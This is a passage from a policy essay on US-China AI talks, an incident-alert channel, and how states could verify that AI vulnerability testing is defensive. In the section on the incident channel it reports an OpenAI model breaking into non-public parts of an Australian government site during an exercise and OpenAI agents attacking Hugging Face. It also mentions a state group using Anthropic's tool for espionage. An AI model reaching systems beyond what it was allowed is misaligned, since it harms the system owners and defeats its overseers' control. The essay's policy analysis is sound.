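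A state could fake the separation by having one employee carry files across on a memory stick, moving people back and forth, or giving both jobs to the same contractor. Governments have also been reluctant to accept real separation. In 2013 a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive branch out of the agency. Obama did not do so, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and spying directorates on the theory that each would learn from the other. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre remains part of GCHQ for much the same reason. Both countries would lose some defensive skill if they fully separated the two jobs, which is partly why doing so would be a convincing signal.

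A deadline for disclosing flaws is easier to write into an agreement. It could, for example, require testers to tell the maker within seven days and publish after 90, whether or not a repair is ready. The obvious way to cheat is to change the date of discovery, as the Chinese database shows. Testers could prevent this by giving the other side a hash of each report on the day they write it, so that anyone could calculate the delay once the report came out. Failing to publish the matching report after 90 days would be a breach.

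A tester can decline to register a flaw. A verifier could look for this by running an openly available model on the same software. If the verifier finds 40 flaws in a week, and the other state's laboratory has reported two after declaring that it tested the same program with a stronger model, the difference would need explaining. This check would work best for easy flaws and would miss the rare and valuable ones that an agency most wants to keep. A state could also appear defensive by disclosing a flaw to the software's maker while still exploiting it, if the state controls the maker or if its hackers can act during the months a repair takes.

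A state gives up less by publishing its testing methods than by disclosing the flaws it finds, but publication is also weaker evidence that the testing is defensive. A foreign laboratory can check a published method by running it on an open-weight model and comparing scores. This would expose an invented result, but not a laboratory that publishes last year's harness and uses this year's for operations. Publication also has a drawback that disclosing flaws does not, because a good method of eliciting attacks helps everyone who wants to attack. The draft code of conduct for biodefence, which allowed secrecy about results but not about the type and location of the work, seems a better guide for AI than complete openness about technique.

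People can reveal what documents leave out. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet institute, defected to Britain and described the germ-weapons work at Biopreparat, revealing more than any satellite had. Inspectors can also seek information through interviews. Chemical weapons inspectors may interview staff at the sites they visit, but only with a representative of the host state present. In Iraq in 2002, the UN Security Council gave inspectors broader powers to interview scientists in private and even to take them and their families abroad. Many scientists refused to talk without a witness or a tape recorder. They may have had nothing to disclose, and they may also have feared that Saddam Hussein's security service would assume they had disclosed something in private.

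A laboratory can coach its staff, so inspectors who interview only the employees they are offered will hear what the host wants. Inspectors could instead choose names at random from a payroll, ask the same question of people who have had no chance to compare answers, and return a year later to see who has been dismissed. This would be harder in small programmes, because everyone in a team of six can guess who talked.

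Whistleblowers can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball invented a story about mobile germ laboratories and told it to German intelligence, and Colin Powell repeated it in his speech to the Security Council in February 2003. A hostile agency could plant a similar accusation against a laboratory that was doing nothing improper, so a tip should lead to an inspection before anyone concludes that the laboratory broke the rules.

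The harder obstacle is legal, because in both the United States and China an employee who tells a rival's inspectors about classified testing commits a serious crime. An agreement would have to create an exception for reports of specified breaches made to a specified body, and both countries' intelligence services would have to tolerate it. Outsiders could read the exception in the law, but employees might still not dare to use it.

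### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The two governments have so far discussed much less than this. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, as saying that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI.

An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. The difference reflected how each side saw the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Washington treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them as one way to support the whole relationship, like the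 old climate talks.

This time finance and trade officials took the lead. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that each country warn the other about AI incidents that affected national security. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Americans had kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Xi Jinping then came to Washington, and on 25 and 26 September the governments announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

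The White House and Chinese texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly in wording. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, and claimed that both leaders had agreed on it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept calling the technology AI. China's commerce ministry also said that a first dialogue had already taken place during the September trade talks, according to the Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

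| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Wider setting | A bilateral dialogue on risks and benefits | The same, with the UN as the main channel for global rules |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | AI must always remain under human control |

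Guo made the remark about the United Nations two days after the announcement, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The remark matters because Trump opposes global regulation of AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated his opposition in Shenzhen.

Some Chinese commentators hoped that the November dialogue would bring details. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific problems next. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue in November will discuss") lists three such problems. The governments should define a major risk and a serious loss of control.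 They should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what to share, and what happens to a state that fails to report. And the discussion should include more countries. The idea of a penalty goes beyond the September announcement, which contained none.

Bessent's plans only partly overlapped with these. In a 10 November speech quoted in ChinaTechNews's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had announced a date for the exchange, who would staff the incident channel, or what would count as an incident.

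It is unclear whether the exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent had said beforehand that their meeting would advance the dialogue. But Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the dialogue nor the channel. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("China-US AI dialogue: what to discuss next"), a column by Gilad Abiri, still said the next round was set for November. Perhaps the Americans count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If officials held a separate session, neither government had publicized it much.

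Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's account includes Xi's broader remark about human control but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Even the agreement Bessent described would allow a person to order an AI system to break into a power grid. In the same interview, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" because hackers were using them, and said that America's lead was the best defence. Chen Yixin had said much the same about American models two months earlier.

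Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What an incident channel could do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, prefers to treat these talks as confidence-building measures, which might make accidental escalation less likely. Lonergan warns against judging them as arms control, because they don't limit anyone's AI, change the balance of power, or include any means of enforcement or verification. In a close Cold War parallel, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once about any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon, an agreement that didn't require them to trust each other.

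An AI channel might have been useful already. EconoTimes mentions that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website for health-insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's personal records. If the website had belonged to a Chinese ministry, an early warning through such a channel would have given Beijing some reason to believe that the intrusion was a mistake.

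A warning only helps, though, if the company notices what its model has done and tells its government before the victim works it out. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' attack on Hugging Face five days after the victim had announced it. A state could also abuse the channel by describing a deliberate operation as a runaway test once somebody had caught it. Timing would therefore be the main evidence that an alert was honest, since a state has little reason to make excuses before the victim has noticed anything. An alert sent later would be weak evidence. Logs showing what the model was told to do would help, but they would also reveal how the test worked.

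The two states also need to agree on what deserves an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. The threshold has to be low enough to cover small intrusions like the Australian one, but not so low that officials receive too many alerts and stop reading them.

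### Safety in parallel, or proof

Sheehan, of the Carnegie Endowment, thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own reasons and talks to the other about how. Officials could share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, while academics and other non-officials discuss less sensitive subjects. Sheehan warns that working out how to test for an ability can be close to working out how to build it. He would share a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, even with an adversary, but keep the discussion more general where the balance was worse. The principle is sensible, although nobody can measure safety and capability that precisely on a common scale. He would also refuse to loosen chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because he thinks a country that adopted such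 measures only as a concession would do so half-heartedly.

He writes that such talks build confidence in the other side's understanding of the risks rather than in its intentions. After a few hours of technical discussion, an expert can usually tell whether the people across the table have thought hard about a risk. This might calm the fear that a rival is racing ahead without precautions. It does much less to calm the fear that the rival is preparing an attack, because a good offensive programme would also employ people who understand the risks.

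Dong wants verification as well as talks. Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice, because Cold War inspectors verified agreements between governments that did not trust each other. Verification of AI should likewise assume that states will try to cheat. Dong accepts that politics would still influence the choice of red lines. An agency could also evade Dong's proposed tamper-proof records by keeping a second model off them. Dong does not discuss the 48-hour rule or the Ministry of State Security's part in testing, and a proposal for mutual proof would be more persuasive if it began with something China could show.

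Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, reject arms control for AI. They argue that arms control depends on counting weapons and capping their number, but AI is a general-purpose ability, and the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign "with no inspectable change in inventory". They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American companies obey it. They note that in 2025, shortly after China's premier offered to lead global AI governance, a Chinese state group used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. The campaign targeted about 30 organizations and penetrated about four. Dodge and Hochberg would instead deny China chips, manufacturing equipment and access to American models.

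They are right about the inventory, but an agreement can do more than count models. Rules on isolating test systems or reporting flaws within a week don't require a cap on the number of models, and the September agreement contains no caps of any kind.

Some of the other arguments are weaker. Dodge and Hochberg write that computing power does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet their own policy depends on governments tracking chips well enough to keep them out of China. They concede that smuggling and rented cloud computers have already undermined this. Their main historical example, Germany's violation of the Treaty of Versailles, was a failure of enforcement rather than verification, because the other powers knew about the violations and lacked the will to respond. Even if a blockade succeeded, Washington would still have to guess the purpose of any testing China did with the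 chips it had.

The inventory argument appears in the section on the state of AI. According to a note at the end, Claude, Anthropic's model, largely wrote that section after developing its ideas in conversation with one of the authors.
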